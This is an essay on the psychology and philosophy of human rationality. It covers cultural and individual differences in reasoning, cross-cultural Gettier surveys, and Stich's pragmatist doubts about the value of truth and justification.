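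In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994), Edward Stein examined what may be the most sophisticated version of the argument, in which the process of reaching reflective equilibrium determines both the norms of reasoning and people's actual competence. He found the argument initially appealing but concluded that it does not show that humans are rational. Cohen answered in the same issue of *Synthese* with *A reply to Stein* (1994), and Stein responded with *Cordoning competence*.

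Reflection changes people, which is one reason to doubt that a single process could determine both the norms of reasoning and people's competence. In Goodman's method, people revise their rules and inferences until the two agree, whereas a psychologist who studies competence wants to know which rules people have now. A student who learns about regression may acquire a rule she didn't have before. If the norms are the rules she would accept after reflection, her present competence can fall short of them. If they are the rules behind her untutored intuitions, Cohen can say that her competence matches them, but he loses Goodman's reason for thinking them justified, which was that they had survived correction.

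The idea that norms come from intuitions still causes difficulty for psychologists who want to describe reasoning without judging it. Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans defended this descriptive approach by criticising inferences from how people *do* reason to how they *ought* to. In *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories*, Buckwalter and Stich (2011) pointed out that Goodman, Rawls and Cohen all seem to rely on such inferences, so Elqayam and Evans need to answer them. Buckwalter and Stich suggested that dual-system theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, may help. If the two kinds of thinking produce conflicting intuitions, someone who knows the right answer about Linda may still feel that Linda must be a feminist bank teller. Cohen would then have to say which of these intuitions belong to the person's competence before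 he could use them to establish how that person ought to reason.

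## Differences in reasoning between cultures and between individuals

Stich replied to Cohen that people may have internalised different rules of reasoning, just as they have internalised different grammars. He had little evidence at the time that they had. In a review of Stich's essays, *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, Winther (2013) reports that Stich's "jaw dropped" when he heard about later research by his former co-author Nisbett comparing East Asians with Westerners. Winther thinks this research persuaded Stich that cognitive diversity was real and not merely possible.

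Two people can reach different conclusions without reasoning differently. If both see a wet road and only one infers that it has rained, the other may know that a street-cleaning truck just went past. Stich's argument depends on finding people who would still disagree if they knew the same things, and such people are hard to identify.

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria ran into this difficulty when he interviewed Uzbek nomads. Science News' *Cultures of Reason* describes how he told one man that all bears in the North are white, and that a friend living there had written to say he had seen a bear. When Luria asked what colour the bear was, the man said he couldn't know and told him to ask the friend.

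The nomad may have been unable to draw the inference, or he may have taken the question to be about a real bear, in which case asking the person who saw it is good advice. Luria found that villagers with even a little schooling usually gave the answer he expected. School teaches people to answer from what a question says, even if they have no reason to believe it. For example, a pupil working out when a train will arrive doesn't ask whether the train exists. The nomad may have lacked this convention rather than a rule of logic.

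### Analytic and holistic thought

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, describe Westerners as more *analytic* and East Asians as more *holistic*. Analytic thinkers focus on an object, assign it to a category and explain its behaviour by rules about that category. Holistic thinkers pay more attention to an object's surroundings and relationships, rely more on experience than on formal logic, and look for a middle way between opposing claims. Nisbett's team mostly studied university students, so a simple lack of schooling can't explain these differences. In one experiment, children saw pictures of a man, a woman and a child and chose the two that went together. American children tended to choose the man and the woman, because both are adults. Chinese children tended to choose the woman and the child, because the mother takes care of the baby.

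Nisbett and colleagues trace the difference to ancient Greece and China, though they admit this part is speculative. Chinese farmers depended on their neighbours and valued harmony, while Greeks lived more by herding, fishing and trade, and enjoyed public debate. In their view, social life directs people's attention, which affects what they believe about causes and therefore how they try to find things out.

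Each style has its own typical mistakes. Korean and American students read about a kind, religious young man who was late to deliver a sermon and came across someone asking for help. Students who weren't told what he did put the chance that he would stop at about 80%. Others were told that he hadn't stopped and were asked what they would have predicted. The Americans still said about 80%, but the Koreans said about 50%, overestimating how much they would have expected the outcome. Americans did worse at judging a writer's opinions from an essay whose side had been assigned to him. Americans who had written such an essay themselves still inferred just as much about his opinions, while Koreans who had done so inferred much less. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity should therefore expect somewhat different errors from the two groups.

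Nisbett and colleagues say that many of the differences are unusually large, often more than one standard deviation, and that some are differences in kind. Two of the studies they draw on found more modest differences.

### Accepting both sides

Most philosophers who believe in a fixed bridgehead would include in it the principle that contradictions are false. Peng and Nisbett argued in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* that Chinese people are more tolerant of apparent contradictions than Americans, who try to decide which side is right. They gave 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing short reports of research on five topics. According to one report, smoking and being skinny often go together among female students; according to the opposing report, heavy doses of nicotine often make people overweight. Some students read one report on each topic and others read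 both, and they all rated how strongly they believed each report they read.

The Americans and the Chinese students agreed about which report in each pair was more believable. Americans who read both reports believed the stronger one more than Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the stronger one less and the weaker one more, so they found the two about equally believable. Neither pattern is entirely reasonable, because opposing evidence shouldn't make people more confident in a claim, and a doubtful claim shouldn't gain support from a more believable one that contradicts it.

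The effect was not large. By Peng and Nisbett's statistics, the difference in how the two groups reacted to opposing reports accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Peng and Nisbett also chose pairs of reports that only seemed to contradict each other. For example, many thin students may smoke even if heavy smoking makes people gain weight. So, unlike Hegel, a student who believed both reports wasn't accepting a contradiction.

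Peng and Nisbett asked 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students about mothers and daughters with conflicting values. The Chinese students looked for a compromise in 72% of their answers, compared with 26% for the Americans. But someone who thinks both sides in a family quarrel are partly to blame doesn't necessarily reason differently from someone who blames the mothers.

The same students also compared arguments for two conclusions, one of which was that Aristotle was wrong to think heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo's argument was from contradiction. If Aristotle were right, a heavy body on top of a light one should fall faster than it would alone, because together they weigh more, but also slower, because the light body holds the heavy one back. Both can't be true, so Aristotle was wrong. The rival argument, from context, was that Aristotle had ignored the weather and other surrounding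 conditions. Across both conclusions, the Chinese students favoured the argument from context in about 55% of their answers and the Americans in about 39%. The difference is moderate, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and the Chinese students still chose the argument from contradiction nearly half the time.

### Following a rule against an impression

The Pope fits the definition of a bachelor because he is an unmarried man, but he isn't much like the bachelors most people know. In *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues studied conflicts of this kind, in which a rule gives one answer and an overall impression gives another. They expected East Asians to rely more on the impression than Americans, but to follow rules just as well when there was no conflict.

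In their first experiment, 61 European American, 61 Asian American and 28 East Asian students at Michigan sorted cartoon animals by planet. Some memorised the rule that any animal with at least three of five features, such as a curly tail, came from Venus and the rest came from Saturn. Others had no rule and relied on their memory of animals they had already sorted. Everyone then sorted new animals. Half of these closely resembled an earlier animal from the same planet. The other half resembled one from the other planet, so the rule and the resemblance conflicted.

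Students who relied on memory did equally well in all three groups. Among those who used the rule, all three groups made more mistakes when the resemblance was misleading, but the increase was larger for East Asians. The contrast with European Americans accounts for about 7% of the relevant variation and is based on few people, since only some of the 28 East Asians used the rule. Asian Americans handled the conflict between rule and resemblance about as well as European Americans, so upbringing is a better explanation than ancestry.

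Norenzayan and colleagues later asked Korean and American students whether various arguments were valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the premises. Koreans seemed more reluctant than Americans to accept a valid argument when they found its conclusion unbelievable. But in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?*, Unsworth and Medin reanalysed the data and pointed out that Koreans said "valid" less often about every kind of argument, including abstract ones that used letters or foreign words instead of familiar ones. The percentages of "valid" answers were as follows.

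| Argument | Koreans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 87 | 92 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 63 | 77 |
| Valid, abstract | 78 | 85 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 18 | 27 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10 | 16 |
| Invalid, abstract | 29 | 40 |

Koreans therefore rejected more valid arguments than Americans did, but also more invalid ones. They correctly judged 77% of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and Americans 80%. For believable conclusions, the figures were 85% and 82%. Unsworth and Medin found no significant difference in accuracy for any kind of argument, and concluded that believability did not influence Koreans more than Americans.

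Accuracy measures this influence only indirectly. Someone who says "valid" whenever he finds the conclusion believable will get more of the valid arguments right and more of the invalid ones wrong, so his overall score may not change. A more direct measure is how much more often each group said "valid" when the conclusion was believable. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, the increase was 16 percentage points for Koreans and 13 for Americans, so the groups hardly differ on this measure too.

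### Attempts to repeat the findings

Another of Norenzayan's experiments showed people a drawing, such as a flower, and asked which of two groups of drawings it was most like. One group resembled it overall, while every member of the other shared a single feature with it, such as a curved stem. Most European Americans chose the group with the shared feature, and most East Asians chose by overall resemblance. But when other researchers gave similar tasks to Americans at a university and online, the Americans consistently chose by overall resemblance. The same researchers found that Korean students mostly used the shared feature when asked to classify and overall resemblance when asked about similarity. The wording made no such difference to the Americans. So small changes in a question can reverse the supposed contrast between the two cultures.

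In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychological studies, including one of Norenzayan's, with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Overall, they found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and other samples. Norenzayan's study was one of three exceptions, in which the size of the effect depended on how closely a society fitted this description. This is some evidence of cultural variation, though the effect may not vary in the way the theory of holistic thought predicts.

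Critics doubt that the project could have detected much variation. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, including Norenzayan himself, object to how it selected its studies and samples. Most participants came from the United States (39%) or similar countries. Many were university students, who may differ less between countries than other people do.

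The evidence on contradiction is also mixed. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) reviewed a decade of research and reported that many studies had replicated the core finding. But in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), the psychologist Hugo Mercier and his colleagues revisited Peng and Nisbett's experiments and did not find the predicted difference. The core finding, as described in the 2010 review, is also about how far people see the *world* as contradictory and constantly changing. Someone who expects constant change has good reason to predict that a rising price will fall. She may reason just as a neighbour who expects the price to keep rising does, but from a different belief about how the world works.

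### Differences within one university

Cohen said that errors of reasoning are failures of performance. If they were only momentary slips, a student who made one on Monday's test would be no more likely than her classmates to make a different one on Tuesday's. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who made errors on one reasoning task were more likely to make errors on others. Scores on several tasks, including the selection task, had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40, where 0 means that scores on two tasks are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

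Stanovich and West also compared students' answers with their total scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test that they used to measure cognitive ability. About 180 students took part in one experiment and about 530 in another. A positive correlation below means that students with higher SAT scores did better.

| Task | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe, or the reverse | 0.47 | 0.41 |
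| Selection task | 0.39 | not included |
| Preferring statistics to a vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Evaluating an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Detecting whether two things vary together | not included | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis without changing several things at once | not included | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision worse because it was easy to imagine a better outcome | not included | 0.21 |
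| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | not included | 0.17 |

The argument that all mammals walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales walk is valid, though its conclusion is false. When Stanovich and West combined scores on all seven tasks in the larger experiment, the correlation with SAT scores rose to 0.55. But ability made almost no difference to whether people were overconfident about their own knowledge, or to how far they projected their opinions onto others.

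A defender of human rationality could attribute the lasting differences to limits of memory and attention, which Cohen sometimes counted as part of performance. But some students with below-average scores for their university gave the standard answer on every one of these tasks. Stanovich and West thought that, for most of the tasks, only a few students with the lowest scores lacked the capacity to find that answer.

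### Whether the abler students are right

Stanovich and West think these correlations can also help us decide which answer is correct. They build on Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the right principle for solving it. If more able students more often turn over the two cards in the standard answer, the others have probably misunderstood something, and we have more reason to trust that answer.

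The method can also provide evidence against a standard answer. Under one principle of decision theory, we should ignore any outcome that would be the same whichever option we chose. Many people violate this principle. When Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments for and against it, the participants found the argument against it at least as convincing, and their choices did not move towards the principle.

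Stanovich and West also object that philosophers who defend ordinary reasoners by rejecting psychologists' norms criticise a norm only when most people break it. If psychologists were poor judges of what is rational, we would also expect them to be wrong about some of the questions that nearly everyone gets "right".

This complaint is fair, but the argument from ability also has a weakness. Both the SAT and reasoning experiments reward people for interpreting questions as intended, so more able students may just be better at guessing what the experimenter means. For the selection task, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether a student understood the rule differently or understood it as intended but reasoned badly.

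Able people can also share a mistake. A good student in 1874 would have been more likely than a poor one to master Coppée's logic textbook, including its mistake about dice. Abler students are also hardly less overconfident than others, so the method gives no support to the usual view that overconfidence is an error. Yet if someone is "90% sure" of many answers and gets only 70% of them right, he has misjudged how much he knows, and we can establish this by counting his correct answers, regardless of how abler students do.

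### A different default or a different competence

Nisbett and colleagues compare ways of thinking to a handyman's tools. People in every culture may have the same tools but reach for different ones. So a student who usually sorts things by resemblance, but can follow a rule when asked, may have the same reasoning competence as one who usually follows rules.

Cohen could accept most of the evidence about cultures, because he can say that people share the same rules and differ in when they use them. Koreans and Americans were equally good at judging abstract arguments. In another experiment, Koreans used categories less than Americans when generalising, but used them more once the experimenter mentioned the category. Chinese people who spoke English grouped words by their relationships more often when tested in Chinese than in English.

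A habit of using one rule rather than another can also be part of a person's competence. Suppose a woman rejects valid arguments whenever their conclusions seem unbelievable. If she does this only until someone points out the conflict, she has a different default strategy. But if she notices the conflict, has time to think and still maintains that an unbelievable conclusion makes an argument invalid, her rule for settling such conflicts is part of her competence. She also has a different standard of good reasoning, which would make her a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead everyone to the same rules. Nisbett and colleagues, citing Stich, suggest that such standards vary between cultures. But the experiment by Peng and Nisbett that comes closest to testing this asked students to choose between arguments, and Chinese students only slightly preferred the one from context.

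The depth of diversity Stich needs depends on which claim he is attacking. To refute a fixed bridgehead with real people, he would need someone who persistently rejects an elementary inference while clearly understanding it, and the students in Beijing and Seoul didn't do that. To refute Cohen, he needs people with different competences. The stable differences among American students are better evidence for this than the differences between cultures, but they could also arise if everyone had the same rules and some people found them harder to apply.

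An experimenter could try to separate these possibilities by studying two students who disagree about an argument. The experimenter would give them plenty of time, teach each to derive the other's answer, and then ask which answer each now accepts. If they came to agree, that would suggest they had differed in strategy or understanding. If each could explain the other's reasoning and still rejected it, Stich would have a much better example of cognitive diversity than a difference in average scores.

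## Surveys of intuitions about knowledge in different cultures

Someone may defend her way of reasoning by saying that it gives her justified beliefs, or knowledge. Stich replied in 1988 that people probably learn from their culture what to count as justified, just as they may learn how to reason. If another culture reasoned very differently from ours, and its reasoning met its standards as well as our reasoning meets ours, comparing each culture's reasoning with its own standards wouldn't tell us which way of reasoning to use. Anyone who appeals to "our" standards therefore needs a reason to prefer them. The other culture in Stich's argument was imaginary, but in 2001 he and two colleagues claimed to have found real people whose standards differed.

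### Bob and the Buick

The surveys' most famous result concerns a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, a woman glances at a clock that has always been reliable and concludes that it is ten past three. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, and infer that knowledge takes more than a justified true belief.

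In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave such stories to students with Western, East Asian or South Asian backgrounds at Rutgers University in New Jersey. In one story, Bob thinks that Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

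Weinberg and colleagues thought East Asians might be more likely to say that Bob knows. His belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, and research by Nisbett's team suggested that East Asians rely more on resemblance when they classify things, while Westerners pay more attention to causes.

Three other stories tested whether East Asians care more about what a person shares with his community. In the first, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always estimates the temperature correctly, though he has no idea this has happened. In the second, the elders of John's community send scientists who do the same to him. In the third, a meteor does it to everyone on Kal's island. In two further stories, someone could have been wrong but isn't. Jim believes sound research on nicotine that tobacco companies could have faked, and Mike recognises a zebra but couldn't have told it from a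 cleverly painted mule.

The table gives the percentage of each group who chose "really knows", where Weinberg and colleagues published the counts.

| Story | Western | East Asian | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and the Buick | 26% of 66 | 57% of 23 | 61% of 23 |
| Charles and the rock | 32% of 189 | 12% of 25 | |
| John and the elders | 35% of 217 | 25% of 20 | |
| Kal's island | 20% of 10 | 32% of 31 | |
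| Jim and nicotine | 11% of 66 | | 30% of 23 |
| Mike and the zebra | 31% of 62 | | 50% of 24 |

Most Western students agreed with the philosophers about Bob, and most of the others didn't. But the groups were small. If two of the 23 East Asian students had answered differently, most of that group would have agreed with the philosophers too. The zebra result is weaker than the probability Weinberg and colleagues report for it, just under 0.05, suggests. That is the chance of getting *exactly* those answers if the groups don't really differ. The usual test adds the chances of all results at least as extreme, which raises the figure to about 0.13. The same calculation gives about 0.01 for the East Asian students' answers about Bob, so chance is a less likely explanation for those.

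The students might have been using "know" just to mean "feel certain". To check this, Weinberg and colleagues added a story about Dave, who has a special feeling that a coin will land heads, and it does. Almost nobody in any group said that Dave knew, so the researchers suggested that all cultures might share some core ideas about knowledge.

### Attempts to find the difference again

Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, gave a wider range of stories to 208 Canadian students, of whom 70 described themselves as white, 53 as South Asian and 24 as East Asian. The students generally thought that the characters in Gettier cases had justified beliefs, but they attributed knowledge to them less often than to characters with ordinary true beliefs. This pattern did not vary by ethnicity. With only 24 East Asian students, though, the study could have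 missed a moderate difference.

In 2015 the philosophers Kim and Yuan repeated the survey about Bob and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's register entry on the 2001 study, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, records this as a failed replication.

Answers given in English by students at an American or Canadian university may not tell us much about people in Kolkata or Tokyo. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, therefore questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages, and analysed the answers of 245 of them. In one of their two Gettier cases, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is hours late getting home from work. He rings a hospital, learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. That patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart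 attack.

Every participant answered two questions about whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. The first asked for a yes or no, and the second offered a choice between saying that he knew and saying that he felt he knew but didn't actually know. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of each national group denied knowledge in each of the two Gettier cases, with no significant difference between countries.

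On the yes-or-no question, only 32.5% to 37.5% of the Bengali-speaking participants in India denied knowledge, compared with a majority in each of the other countries. Machery and colleagues suspect that the translation caused this difference, because the Bengali word *jáná* doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing.

The same problem arose with the man who called a ketch a "yawl". People who say that Paul *jáná* may have a different view of what knowledge requires, or they may share our view and use a word with a broader meaning. Their answers to the second question suggest that the word has a broader meaning, since most of them denied that Paul really knew once they could say that he only felt he did.

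Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, then tested the story about Paul at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed 2,230 people's answers. At 23 of the sites, most people denied knowledge when offered the choice between knowing and only thinking one knows. These majorities were usually between 70% and 90%. About three quarters of the Nasa participants in Colombia, who live in a non-industrial society, denied knowledge. The exception was a group of Bedouins in Israel, but it had only 21 members.

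Answers to the yes-or-no question varied much more. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, most people said that Paul knew. In Portugal, Britain, the United States, Brazil, China and South Korea, a clear majority said that he didn't. At the other 13 sites, neither answer was clearly ahead. These differences don't fit the pattern suggested by the 2001 survey, since the majority answer was the same in China as in the United States, and the same in France as in Iran.

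The 2017 survey also found no difference between men and women, although other researchers had reported one for Gettier cases. The philosopher Hamid Seyedsayamdost had already looked for that difference in three smaller samples without finding it.

### What the answers depend on

Because the two questions gave such different results, it matters whether the second one led people towards the philosophers' answer. It describes Paul's mistake for them, which might make them more likely to deny that he knows. Machery and colleagues' 2015 survey somewhat reduces this worry. It included a story about a man looking at a red table in good light, and far fewer people said that he only felt he knew the table was red, so the wording doesn't make people deny knowledge in every story. The 2017 survey had no comparable story, and one would be useful at the sites where the two questions' results differed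 most.

Other wording choices also affect people's answers. According to Nagel and colleagues, an earlier study found that people were more likely to deny knowledge when the options were "really knows" and "only believes", as in the 2001 survey, than when they were "knows" and "does not know". A forced choice also hides whether someone is sure of her answer or guessing. In 2017, Machery and colleagues asked people how certain they were and found much the same pattern among the more confident.

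The philosopher Ernest Sosa raised a different doubt about the 2001 survey. Readers add details to a story, and people from different cultures may add different ones. A student might assume that Jill is loyal to American cars and would never replace a Buick with a Toyota. Bob would then have a good reason to believe that Jill drives an American car, even though her Buick was stolen. This student could agree with the philosophers about what knowledge is and still say that Bob knows. Her answer wouldn't reveal a different standard, just as a student's choice of cards doesn't reveal bad logic if she misunderstood the rule. Researchers could test this by adding to the story that Jill doesn't care where her cars come from.

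Machery and colleagues excluded people who thought the character's belief was unjustified, since those people weren't judging a justified true belief. This and other exclusions reduced the 2015 sample from 521 to 245. When they analysed all 409 people who had understood the stories, the Bengali speakers still differed from the other groups on the yes-or-no question but not on the other question.

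Agreement can also be misleading, because two cultures might both deny that Paul knows but have different ideas about what else knowledge requires, and those ideas might lead them to disagree about another story. Machery and colleagues therefore claim only that many languages have a word for something more demanding than justified true belief, not that everyone has the same concept of knowledge.

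### Whether possible diversity is enough

Because of the later surveys, Stich can no longer use his best-known example of people who actually have different standards. He co-authored two of those surveys and accepted this, but he did not accept that people everywhere have the same philosophical intuitions. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, a debate published by Daily Nous, he and Machery argue that the wider research shows significant variation between groups. They had earlier cited robust differences between cultures in judgments about what a name refers to. Those judgments aren't about knowledge, though, and even Gettier cases are only indirectly relevant to reasoning, since people who agree that Paul doesn't know where his wife is may still disagree about whether a number that keeps losing at roulette is due to come up.

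Stich's original argument needed no survey, because it required only that people with other standards be possible. Some philosophers objected that being able to describe such people without contradiction doesn't show that a human mind could work that way. Weinberg and colleagues were unconvinced, but conceded for the sake of argument that there might be a case for preferring standards based on real people's intuitions to standards based on merely imaginable ones. Their survey was meant to show that real people's intuitions differ too, so that the concession wouldn't weaken their argument. Others have since failed to repeat its main result, so the objection matters again.

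As with reflective equilibrium, an imaginary exception can refute a defender of "our" standards if she says that our intuitions define what justification is, but not if she says only that they are good evidence of it. Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, treats intuitions as evidence and points out that philosophers in both West and East have relied on them for centuries. To answer her, Stich needs to show that people actually disagree, or give some other reason to think the intuitions are unreliable.

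Universal agreement wouldn't show that the intuitions were right. Machery and colleagues suggested in 2015 that people everywhere deny knowledge in Gettier cases because of an innate set of ideas about knowledge. That would explain the agreement, but innate ideas can be mistaken. The imaginary culture therefore still raises a fair question about what makes our standards good, apart from our all sharing them. The question is less urgent if there are no actual rival standards to choose.

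There may be rival views of knowledge within each culture. A quarter of the Western students in 2001 said that Bob knew, and a sizeable minority at most of the sites in 2017 said the same of Paul. Machery and colleagues found that more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. They estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60% of the most conscientious would. Nobody has a good explanation for this, or a reason to think that less conscientious people are better judges of knowledge. Machery and colleagues conclude that if we have no reason to prefer one group's judgment to another's, we should suspend our own judgment.

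Machery and colleagues do see a reason to prefer the judgment of reflective people. Participants also took a short test of three problems whose tempting answers are wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among those who got all three right as among those who got none right. Machery and colleagues infer that people who say Paul knows are making a performance error. They compare it to rejecting the sentence "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until one sees that "man" is the verb. But reflective people, like Stanovich and West's abler students, may just be better at guessing the expected answer.

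Reflection may also lead people to adopt different standards. Nagel and colleagues describe a study in which most people gave the philosophers' answer to a Gettier case right after reading a clear example of knowledge or ignorance, but not right after reading a more doubtful one. Weinberg and colleagues had suspected that the order of examples could have lasting effects, so that two groups discussing the same cases in different orders might settle on different standards and then refuse to change them. An experimenter could test this by having groups from a single culture discuss the cases in different orders over several weeks and then hear each other's arguments. If the groups still disagreed, Stich would have an actual example of diversity within one culture.

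## Judging ways of thinking by their consequences instead of by truth

Even if people everywhere shared our standards of justification, we could still ask why anyone should want to meet them. Stich thinks most of us would not value meeting them for its own sake once we saw clearly what they involve. He thinks the same about having true beliefs. On his view, a way of thinking is good if it helps people get what they value.

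Stich summarised his case in 1991 with a thought experiment. A genie offers to change how our minds form beliefs. One change would give us more justified beliefs and fewer unjustified ones, and another would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Such beliefs would be *intrinsically* valuable if we wanted them for their own sake, and *instrumentally* valuable if they led to other things we want. Stich argues that for most of us they are neither. He gives the same argument for justification and for truth, which is that each is one of many similar notions, we happen to have inherited it, and nothing about it gives us a reason to prefer it to the others.

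### Justified or JUSTIFIED*

Stich illustrates this with an account of justification by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In 1986 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the psychological process behind it would produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. That depends on where the process operates, since eyesight would be useless in a world where a demon deceived everyone. Goldman thought our intuitions fit best with judging the process by how it would do in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about what exists are true. But we could instead judge it by how it does in the actual world, or require a higher proportion of true beliefs. Each change gives a slightly different notion, which Stich calls JUSTIFICATION*. If the Genie offered Stich either more justified beliefs or more JUSTIFIED* ones, he wouldn't know how to choose.

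Goldman took this to be an argument from cultural diversity, and suggested that if other languages have other notions of justification, we might add them to our own. Stich replied that the alternatives exist whether or not anyone uses them. He also distinguished applying a standard from caring about it. For example, a culture might value beliefs that agree with a revered text. Stich said he could learn to identify those beliefs, but he would not value having them.

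*Epistemic Normativity* (Kornblith 1993) defends the value of truth against Stich but agrees with him on this point. If someone asks what is good about reliable processes, Goldman can only answer that "justified" is a term of praise and that we apply it to the beliefs such processes produce. That answer explains what the word means but gives no reason to want the beliefs. Goldman also said he was willing to consider improvements to the ordinary notion of justification, and he would need a standard other than that notion to recognise one.

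### One mapping among many

Stich assumes that beliefs are states of the brain. To call a brain state true, we need an *interpretation function*, which maps mental states to the conditions under which they count as true. Take the belief that Stich would express by saying "Thales drank water." The function that fits our intuitions maps one part of this belief to a certain Greek sage and another part to H₂O, so the belief is true if and only if that sage drank H₂O. A second function maps the "water" part to H₂O *or* XYZ, where XYZ is the liquid that fills the lakes of Twin Earth. The same belief is then TRUE* if and only if the sage drank either liquid. A third function might map the "Thales" part to some other ancient Greek, giving us TRUTH**.

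These functions fit our intuitions less well, but Stich thinks the usual one has little else to recommend it. A thought about Socrates is linked to him by a chain of causes that passes through centuries of books, while a thought about a child may be linked to that child by a much shorter chain, such as seeing the child across a table. He thinks we group these chains together only because we intuitively count them all as ways of referring to something. He concludes that someone who values true beliefs for their own sake is letting her values be determined by tradition. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, quotes Stich's description of this as "a profoundly conservative choice".

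The philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that the argument misses the *immanent* notion of truth, which a person applies only to beliefs built from her own concepts. Stich answered that this notion is even more conservative. Suppose the Genie offers to teach a schoolboy chemistry, including the belief that hydrogen has a valence of +1. The boy doesn't yet have the concept of valence, so his present notion of immanent truth doesn't apply to that belief. If he valued immanent truth, he should turn the offer down. Harman could say that the boy wants his beliefs to be true in whatever concepts he comes to have. That seems closer to what people who care about truth want.

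Solomon argues that having many notions of truth doesn't justify indifference to all of them. If several notions are equally acceptable, we should give up the idea that only one set of sentences is correct, but Stich shows only that an occasional true sentence might not be TRUE*. Someone who wants to be home by midnight needn't care which of two official time standards her clock follows if they differ by a second, but she still has a reason not to use a clock that is three hours slow. Similarly, a person could be indifferent between truth and a closely related notion but strongly prefer either to falsehood.

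The philosopher William Lycan agreed with Stich that truth seems an odd notion compared with similar ones, but he likened our use of it to driving on the right. Neither side of the road is better, and since everyone needs to use the same one, switching would take a lot of effort and bring no benefit. Stich doubted that we use the notion of truth much in communication. He also pointed out that a road has only two sides, whereas we could move from truth to a more useful notion by a series of small changes.

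### The plane that crashes

Truth may have no special value for its own sake, and Stich argues that true beliefs aren't always the most useful ones either. In his example, Harry correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45, so he arrives on time, boards, and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left later, he would have missed it and survived. We could define TRUTH* to match truth about everything except the flight's departure time, so that the belief in the later time is TRUE* and the belief in 7:45 is not. Harry would have been better off with TRUE* beliefs than with true ones.

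Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, replies that this is judging a gamble by its result. Suppose you lose $1,000 if someone draws an ace from a pack of cards and win $1,000 otherwise. This is a good bet, even if the card turns out to be an ace. Harry's true belief was a good bet too, because very few planes crash.

Loewer supports this with a calculation. In his version, Harry's plane leaves at either eight or nine, and Harry thinks the two equally likely. He also thinks there is a 2% chance that the eight o'clock plane will crash, whether or not he is on it. He can leave home at seven, in time for either plane, or sleep longer and leave at eight, in time only for the later one. The table shows how much Harry values each outcome.

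| | Booked at eight, plane crashes | Booked at eight, plane is safe | Booked at nine, other plane crashes | Booked at nine, other plane is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

If Harry has to decide without checking the time, he should leave at seven, which has an expected value of 9.9, compared with 9.5 for leaving at eight. Now suppose he can check first. If the plane leaves at eight, he will leave home at seven, which is then worth 98% of 10, or 9.8. If it leaves at nine, he will leave home at eight, which is worth 11. The average is 10.4, so checking is worth 0.5 to him. If he instead acquired the TRUE* belief, he would sleep in when his plane left at eight and get up too early when it left at nine, for an average of 9.0. (Loewer gives 8.9, because of a small slip.)

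By a person's own estimates, free and accurate information about her choices never makes her expected outcome worse, since she could always ignore it and do what she had already planned. It improves her expected outcome whenever it has some chance of changing her decision.

Harry would do better still with a policy of believing whatever would turn out best for him, but he has no way to follow it. To know that he would be better off with the wrong departure time, he would have to know that the plane was going to crash, and then he could use that true belief to stay home.

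The calculation uses Harry's own probabilities, and Loewer admits that if these are badly wrong, learning the truth may do him more harm than good. If most eight o'clock planes crashed and Harry didn't know it, he would be safer believing the wrong time. Loewer cites ordinary experience as evidence that such cases are unusual. People who look at accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treatment get better results. If people's probabilities were usually as wrong as Harry's are in this example, humans wouldn't have survived.

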